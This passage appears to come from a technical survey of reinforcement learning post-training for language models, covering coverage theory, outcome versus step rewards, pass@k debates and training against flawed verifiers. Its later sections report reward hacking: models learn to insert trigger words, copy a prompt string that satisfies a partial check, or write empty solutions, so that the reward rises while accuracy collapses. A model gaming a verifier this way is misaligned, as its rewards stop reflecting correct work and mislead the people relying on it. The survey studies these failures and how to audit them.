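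Apart from a constant, the next-token loss on whole chains is the average logarithm of this ratio. The average can be low even if the ratio is huge on some problems. Suppose the data contains one correct chain per problem. Model A writes it with probability 1/148 on every problem. Model B always writes it on 90% of problems, but only once in 485 million attempts on the rest. The average logarithm is 5 for A and 2 for B, so B has the lower loss. But with 1,000 attempts per problem, reinforcement learning would find rewards on nearly every problem starting from A, and on only 90% starting from B.

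The loss of a whole chain also tends to grow with its length. A general bound on the number of attempts, computed from the loss, is e^(gap/ε), where the gap is the average logarithm above and ε is the share of failures allowed. For a gap of 5 and an ε of 10%, the bound is 5 × 10^21 attempts, although model A needs only a few hundred per problem.

Next-token prediction can still produce good coverage, and Chen and colleagues prove a bound on Cov_N with no explicit dependence on chain length. A model that gives a training chain 1/N of its true probability loses log N in log-likelihood relative to the true distribution. If it does this on many chains, it can't have the highest likelihood, so maximum-likelihood training won't select it. Rare chains that never appear in the data can make the loss infinite but hardly affect coverage. For example, if one response in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a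 sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. A model that gives this kind zero probability has infinite loss but leaves only 0.1% of responses uncovered.

The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true data distribution and that this distribution covers the task. In experiments on a graph reasoning task, the loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, the coverage profile predicted success within N attempts better than the loss did. Computing the coverage profile exactly requires the true probabilities, so a developer can usually only estimate substitutes for it.

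*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of coverage. Three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model solved one competition problem in 26.6%, 3.9% and 0% of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, the first two rates rose to 85.9% and 10.2%, while the third stayed at 0%. These results fit the theory, but they come from one problem, and a model with a true success rate of 1% would also fail all 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time.

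### When outcome rewards cost little more than step rewards

An outcome reward does not show which step caused a success or failure. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning without this information is not much harder if the data has good coverage. The learner has a fixed set of chains, each labeled only with its total reward. It searches a class of step-reward functions for the one whose sums over each chain best fit these totals. It can then use this function to estimate the missing step rewards and apply any method that requires them.

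The relevant measure of coverage compares how often the best policy and the data make each choice in each state at a single step, rather than how often they produce a whole chain. Suppose a machine has two states, and at each step the learner keeps the state or flips it. The data comes from random choices, while the best policy follows a fixed sequence of 20 choices. That sequence is about a million times more common under the best policy than in the data. But at any given step, each combination of state and choice appears in at least a quarter of the random chains, so the step-level ratio C is at most 4.

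With only outcome rewards, the learner needs on the order of T³ · C · log(|R|/δ)/ε² chains to predict a policy's value to within ε, where R is the class of step-reward functions. Methods that use step rewards need about C/ε² chains, so outcome rewards add at most a polynomial factor in T. For a million candidate functions, ε = 10% and δ = 1%, the formula gives 59 million chains for the 20-step machine, while a bound based on whole chains would give 1.9 billion. For 50 steps, the formula gives about 920 million and the whole-chain bound about 2 × 10^18.

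The proof is difficult because errors in the estimated step rewards can cancel. An estimate might be 0.3 too high at step 2 and 0.3 too low at step 5, and the total would still be right. A new policy might then produce chains where the first error occurs without the second. The change-of-measure argument rules this out for most chains.

1. Consider a state that the data visits often. What happens after this state does not depend on how the chain reached it, so the data combines many beginnings with many endings.
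2. If the error of the beginnings varied, no single ending could cancel it for all of them. Since the totals are nearly right, all beginnings that reach this state must have nearly the same error, and all endings must have nearly the opposite error.
3. States where this fails are rare in the data. The new policy visits them at most C times as often, so they are rare under the new policy too.
4. On all other chains, the error up to each state is almost fixed by that state. At the last step there is no ending left to cancel it, so the total error must be small.

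The mean squared error in the total reward under the new policy is at most of order T³ · C times the mean squared error under the data.

The argument works only if different chains can reach the same state. In the usual description of a language model, the state is all the text so far, so two chains that differ once never share a state again. Jia and colleagues point out that step-level coverage then becomes as demanding as whole-chain coverage. Their theorem still limits the advantage of step rewards on a fixed dataset, but C may grow exponentially with T.

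They also show how to derive step rewards from outcomes. The advantage of a step is the change it makes to the expected final reward under some fixed policy. If the chance of success goes from 50% to 80%, then to 40%, then to 100%, the advantages are +30, −40 and +60 points. Their sum is +50, which is the final reward minus the initial chance. Maximising the total advantage therefore maximises the true reward, whichever fixed policy is used. Adding up the chances themselves would not work. A failed chain with chances of 95%, 95% and 0% would score 1.9, more than the 1.8 for a successful one with 40%, 40% and 100%.

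### When step rewards are exponentially cheaper

In online reinforcement learning, the learner collects its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coverage of a dataset with coverability. A task has coverability C if some single distribution over states and actions covers every policy to within a factor of C. The learner does not need to know this distribution. With only outcome rewards, it can learn a good policy in on the order of C · d · T³/ε² attempts, where d measures the size of the function classes. This number is within about a factor of T of what a comparable method needs with step rewards.

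The same paper describes a class of two-step tasks whose rewards have a simple d-dimensional structure, but which have no useful bound on coverability. For these tasks, step rewards allow learning from about d²/ε² attempts, while outcome rewards require a number of attempts exponential in d.

Adding two informative rewards can hide the information in both, as a simplified example (not from the paper) shows. The learner picks a direction in d dimensions, and x measures its overlap with a hidden direction. The first step's reward is x, and the second's is 0.5 − x if x is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the learner sees each step's reward, it can find the hidden direction in about d attempts, because x is linear. If it sees only the total, it gets exactly 0.5 unless x exceeds 0.5. In 100 dimensions, a random direction exceeds that threshold less than once in 250,000 attempts.

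Coverage matters differently if step rewards change what the learner writes next. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a linear autoregressive model in which every problem has one correct response of T tokens and the correct token always scores higher than the others by a margin γ. If the base model writes the correct response with probability α, a variant of REINFORCE can raise this probability to 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² outcome rewards, up to logarithmic factors. If the base model is no better than uniform guessing over k tokens, α is k^(−T), and in the worst case the number of outcome rewards needed grows exponentially in T for any algorithm.

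With a reward after every token, the dependence on T is linear, because the learner can find the right first token before looking for the second. A verifier that checks steps while a model answers has the same advantage. The theorem by Jia and colleagues does not cover this benefit, because they compare two ways to label the same chains.

The result also differs from the polynomial number of rewards in the model of Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, where the reward for one response carries information about others. Here, only one response is correct and the reward is 0 or 1, so a failure rules out only the response that was tried.

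| Source | Main assumption | Cost of outcome rewards compared with step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Fixed data covers the steps of the policies considered | At most about T³ times as many chains |
| Chen, Jia and colleagues | Some distribution covers the steps of every policy | At most about T times as many attempts |
| Chen, Jia and colleagues | Rewards have a d-dimensional structure, without a bound on coverability | Exponential in d instead of about d² |
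| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu | The base model is close to uniform guessing | Exponential in T instead of linear |

### An optimiser can destroy good coverage

Even when the base model has excellent coverage, a given algorithm may not use it. Huang and colleagues construct a single problem for which the base model finds the best response within six attempts on average, yet REINFORCE needs exponentially many updates. They use exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between parameters causes the slow learning.

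A small calculation shows how this can begin. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 17%, and another has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 50%. The remaining probability is spread thinly over a huge number of responses with no reward. REINFORCE changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The average reward is 0.62, so the best response's score rises by 0.065 times the step size, and the second-best's rises by 0.14 times the step size. After normalisation, the probability of the best response falls, even though the average reward rises.

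In the theorem, the probability of the best response falls to about e^(−c/√ε) for a constant c before the policy comes within ε of the best reward. The algorithm then recovers slowly, because its updates are proportional to that tiny probability. A penalty for drifting from the base model does not prevent this drop, because a penalty weak enough to allow an error as small as ε has little effect until coverage is already very poor.

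The remedy is to use a strong penalty but periodically reset its reference to the current model, so that the model changes only by a small, safe amount between resets. For models with fixed features, Huang and colleagues prove that the base model's coverage governs how many samples and updates variants of GRPO and related algorithms need when they use these resets.

The collapse on a single problem requires graded rewards. If rewards are only 0 or 1, the average reward on one problem equals the probability of a correct response, so the two rise together. With many problems and shared parameters, though, progress on some problems can still reduce coverage on others, as in the two-skill example.

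### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Experimenters usually measure coverage with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. To estimate it with less noise, they draw n ≥ k responses per problem, count the c correct ones, and average 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a problem with two correct responses out of ten, the estimate of pass@5 is 78%.

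Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose it raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 100% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0%. Average pass@1 over the two problems rises from 11% to 50%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained by reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at large k. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128.

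They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training with GRPO.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that a trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues also read the chains for the hardest solved problems in a set of school mathematics. They found a correct chain for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes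 existing reasoning easier to sample. Training on chains from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

The headline loss of coverage did not occur with every algorithm. Of six tested on the same test problems, three ended with a pass@256 slightly above the base model's 69.1%. In the table, most of the loss on test problems comes after step 150, when accuracy on training problems is still rising quickly but accuracy on test problems has nearly levelled off.

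That timing fits the explanation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). It tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training, while other problems stopped being solved. The total can therefore stay stable even as the set of solved problems changes. Training only on problems from the hardest group raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. But 256 failures do not show that the base model cannot solve a problem. If q is 0.2%, the base model fails 256 times in a row 60% of the time, and a second batch of attempts would solve some of these problems without any training.

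*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. Its method protects the model's ability to solve these problems during training, and most of the method's advantage came from preserving that ability. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. Wen and colleagues had earlier reported evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. When both the answer and the reasoning had to be correct, a trained model kept its lead over the base model up to 1,024 attempts.

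Studies of the models' internal activity also reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that training changed the distribution of outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identified 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. These findings are compatible because they concern different features. Neither study measures whether the base model could have written the same chains with more attempts.

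A language model that samples from all its tokens gives every possible chain some probability, so "beyond the base model" can only mean beyond what it can solve in a certain number of attempts. The rewriting experiment of Abdulsalam and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence for new abilities than a change in pass@256, because their base model had failed the hardest problems even with 1,024 attempts at each. The theory allows such gains because the model uses the same parameters for different problems. Rewards on easier problems can raise q on harder ones that have not yet earned a reward. A curriculum overcomes poor coverage in the same way.

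## Training against a verifier that makes mistakes

The results on coverage and curricula mostly assume an accurate reward, but real verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. A rule may reject "0.5" because the answer key lists "1/2", and a set of tests may pass a program with a bug. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. In one comparison they cite, a rule-based checker for mathematics rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

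Suppose a verifier accepts correct responses with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. A round of training on accepted responses multiplies the odds of a correct response by t/f, just as each round doubled the odds of a long chain in the parity task. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the verifier misjudges one response in five, but each round still quadruples the odds. A model that starts at 10% correct reaches 31% after one round, 64% after two, 88% after three and 97% after four.

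Learning is much slower if the verifier accepts almost everything. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured a language model that judged its own answers to competition problems and flagged only 9–13% of the wrong ones. That makes f about 0.9, so the odds take six or seven rounds to double even if t is 1.

### A rare error that always passes

The odds rule treats all wrong responses alike. The following calculation, which is not from the papers, adds a rare kind of wrong response that the verifier always accepts. At the start, 10% of the model's responses are correct, and the rare kind occurs 1/500 as often as correct responses. The verifier still accepts 80% of correct responses and 20% of other wrong ones.

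| Rounds | Correct | Wrong, always accepted | Other wrong | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.02% | 90% | 26% |
| 6 | 99% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 80% |
| 20 | 85% | 15% | 0% | 83% |
| 28 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 90% |
| 40 | 6% | 94% | 0% | 99% |

The ratio of the rare kind to correct responses grows by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, each round. It starts at 1 to 500 and grows by a factor of 517 over 28 rounds, which makes the rare kind slightly more common than correct responses. The reward keeps rising while accuracy falls from 99% to 6%.

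Testing the verifier before training would probably not reveal the problem. The rare kind raises the share of wrong responses the verifier accepts only from 20% to 20.02%, and a random sample of 1,000 responses has an 82% chance of containing no examples of it.

### A threshold for random errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO with a verifier that makes random errors. The chance that a response passes depends only on whether it is correct, so all wrong responses are equally likely to pass. They model each problem separately and give each type of solution its own adjustable score.

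Correct responses earn t on average and wrong ones f, so their average advantages differ by (t − f)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With J = t − f, and with one type of correct and one type of wrong response, the probability p of a wrong response changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where t on the left stands for training time. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is negative, p rises towards 1, and if J is 0, training has no direction. The threshold is the same as in the odds rule, since t/f exceeds 1 exactly when t exceeds f.

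The sign of J also gives the direction of change in the example with the rare error, but there J changes between rounds. It starts at 0.6 and turns negative by round six, when most of the remaining wrong responses are the kind that always passes.

To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. They used groups of eight responses, no penalty for drift and five runs per setting. The model solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training.

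| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because J/σ also depends on the type of error. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is 1.56 when the verifier's only errors are rejecting correct programs and 0.68 when its only errors are accepting wrong ones. The same formula gives the opposite order for problems that the model solves more than half of the time.

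Results from other experiments differ on which error does more harm. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and found that accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered average accuracy from 48.4% to 46.8%, while rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered it to 47.8%. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that rejecting correct answers did more harm to two small models on school mathematics. The results may differ partly because the problems were harder for some models than for others.

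### Whether noise lowers the final accuracy

Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is positive, random errors change the speed of learning but not its end point. Their runs are consistent with this but do not prove it, because accuracy still differed between settings when training stopped.

When training penalizes drift from the base model, random verifier errors do strictly lower the final accuracy, even with unlimited training, as El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. The size of the drop depends on the penalty weight β. For a problem with a base success rate of 10%, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, their formula gives a final accuracy of about 55% at β = 0.5, compared with nearly 100% for a perfect verifier. At β = 0.1, the accuracy is above 99.9% with either verifier.

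In experiments from *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, models trained with noisy verdicts remained less accurate than those trained without noise, even with more computation. Sampling more responses per problem brought sharply diminishing returns.

If the error rates are known, the learner can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) proposes two methods. The backward correction replaces the reward r with (r − f)/(t − f), where t is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct response and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, an accepted response earns 1.33 and a rejected one −0.33, so the average is exactly 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. When t − f is small, dividing by it makes the rewards very noisy. The forward correction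 reweights the gradient and needs only the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects.

GRPO's normalisation would cancel a simple rescaling of the rewards, so both corrections have to be applied after it. Both also assume random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the answer key contained wrong answers that the model tended to give.

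Correlation between errors also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems and sometimes inverted the verdicts on all eight responses to a problem. When this happened up to 20% of the time, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training without noise, though the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of almost three points. At 30%, the average score stayed within about two points.

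Inverting a whole group's verdicts reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability p, the average update before clipping is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At a rate of 10%, inverting whole groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while inverting verdicts on single responses lowered it to 0.864.

One reason for the difference is the effect of inversions on groups in which all eight programs fail. Inverting all eight verdicts leaves the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. Inverting only one gives a wrong program an advantage of 2.65. If each verdict is independently inverted with a probability of 10%, at least one is inverted in 57% of these groups.

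The experiment drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the model could not learn to exploit them.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier error systematic if it depends on the problem and the response, for example on whether the response contains a certain word. The rate of systematic errors can change during training, because the model can learn to trigger or avoid them.

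They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with 256 responses per step and four responses per problem. An exact checker measured true accuracy, while a version of the checker with one deliberate flaw provided the reward.

| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
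| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models started at 20.6% and 16.2%. Both learned to avoid the formula marker, so a verifier that wrongly rejected it did little lasting harm. Even when the verifier rejected every response in English, Qwen recovered by answering in Chinese.

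The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned the behaviour that usually accompanies each word. Responses that began with "Certainly" still contained mostly correct arithmetic, while those with "python" contained code and an invented output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. They trained 51 more models with different three-word triggers. Common triggers tended to cause collapse if their conditional advantage was negative, and stopped progress early if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared during training.

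Lowering the verifier's error rate can make the trained models worse. When the verifier accepted close answers on only one side of the true value, it accepted fewer wrong answers than before, but the models became less accurate. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward taught them to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

Using the exact checker at every tenth step largely prevented progress from stopping early, but it had to be used at every second step to prevent collapse. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

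The researchers designed these flaws to be easy to study. Natural flaws do not always have such effects. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which incomplete tests inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on new problems. In that case, the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. In another case, a language model served as the verifier, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

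### When accepted errors displace correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for systematic errors to spread. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and training that follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate. Let q be the share of wrong responses among those accepted. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. Then q grows exactly when

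(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q when the gradients are held fixed, so accepted errors can reinforce their own growth.

If each of the three kinds of response has its own parameter, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. Accepted errors become more likely relative to correct responses only if they already make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. With shared parameters, this can happen even when they make up less than half, for instance if the wrong responses are easier to learn.

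Moya and colleagues tested training against a flawed verifier with a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a string in which only those two were correct, so copying it would satisfy the verifier. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct and wrongly accepted responses, plus some rejected ones. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

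They also prove that such errors cannot be detected from the problems, responses, verdicts and gradients of training alone, because these would be exactly the same if every accepted response were correct. A person or program that judges the responses independently can still find errors, because that judgement adds information.

In the proposed remedy, an auditor labels some accepted responses as correct or wrong. The update then includes a step that lowers the probability of known errors, after removing any part of that step that would change the acceptance rate. In the same task, auditing every accepted response gave 97.2% correct responses, and auditing a quarter of them gave 95.2%. The theorem behind the method assumes that the audits cover every accepted error, so it does not guarantee the second result.

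### Which learned verifiers can serve as a reward

The guarantees for learned verifiers differ in how well they limit t and f during training. Simple verification, the weakest guarantee, bounds a verifier's average error on chains from a fixed source. If only 1% of those chains are correct, a verifier with 5% error could reject every correct chain, making t equal to 0. Even if t is high at first, the guarantee allows the verifier to always accept chains with some rare fault.

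A trustable verifier that learned from all gold-standard chains gives a much safer reward. A model's accuracy is at least its acceptance rate minus ε, the share of problems on which the verifier may fail. This holds even after training against that verifier, provided the problems come from the same distribution. With ε at 5%, if the verifier accepts 99% of a model's chains, at least 94% are correct.

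The unanimity rule never rewards an incorrect chain, but it may reward few chains at all. It is guaranteed to pass most correct chains from the reference source, but the model being trained may write correct chains in a different style, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The online mistake bounds hold even if the generator reacts to every verdict, but they assume that an expert corrects each mistake immediately. If the expert checks only a random quarter of the chains, the bound on the expected number of mistakes is four times as large. For majority vote with a million verifiers, it rises from 19 to 76.

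GRPO usually scores a whole batch before anyone can correct the verifier. If an expert then checks the entire batch, mistakes can occur in at most 19 batches, but one flaw in the verifier can affect every response in a batch. With 256 responses per batch, there can be up to 4,864 wrong verdicts.

### Retraining the verifier as the generator changes

Retraining the verifier on new outputs can remove a flaw that was too rare to find at first. In the example with the rare error, 1,000 responses from the base model have an 18% chance of containing the error. After ten rounds, 1,000 responses contain about 18 examples of it. If retraining lowers the acceptance rate for this error from 100% to 20%, the odds of the error relative to a correct response fall by a factor of four in each later round.

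Fresh labels also give a guarantee for one idealised round. Suppose the verifier errs on at most a fraction ε of the current model's responses and accepts a fraction a of them. At most ε/a of the accepted responses are wrong, so a model that learned to reproduce the accepted responses exactly would be right with probability at least 1 − ε/a, which is 90% for ε = 1% and a = 10%. Choosing a verifier with this error rate from 1,000 candidates, one of which is perfect, takes about 1,150 labels at 99% confidence. If the model is right only once in 1,000 attempts, ε has to be far smaller, and an error rate of 0.01% takes about 115,000 labels.

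This argument does not extend directly to neural networks, because an update can also raise the probability of responses that were not in the sample. A new kind of error might then become common before the next retraining.

Systems that train the generator and verifier together have shown other problems. *V₁* (2026) trains one model to solve programming problems and compare solutions, using its latest outputs for both tasks. The paper warns that if the model earns rewards for recognising pairs of wrong solutions, it can start writing empty ones because they are easy to judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also trains a model to verify its own responses, and found that training the verifier on labelled examples did not fully prevent inflated rewards. Because the two tasks share parameters, updates to the generator can make the verifier more lenient, so the method adds a penalty for approving failed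 items.

No theorem yet guarantees that a generator and a verifier will end up accurate when both learn. *Verify to Amplify* covers a verifier that learns while the generators stay fixed, and Moya and colleagues cover a generator that learns from a fixed verifier. Rad and colleagues' equation allows t and f to change over time but does not predict how they change, and the paper leaves joint training to future work. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) proves a result about the incentives of models trained together in different roles, but says the result does not show that their training converges.
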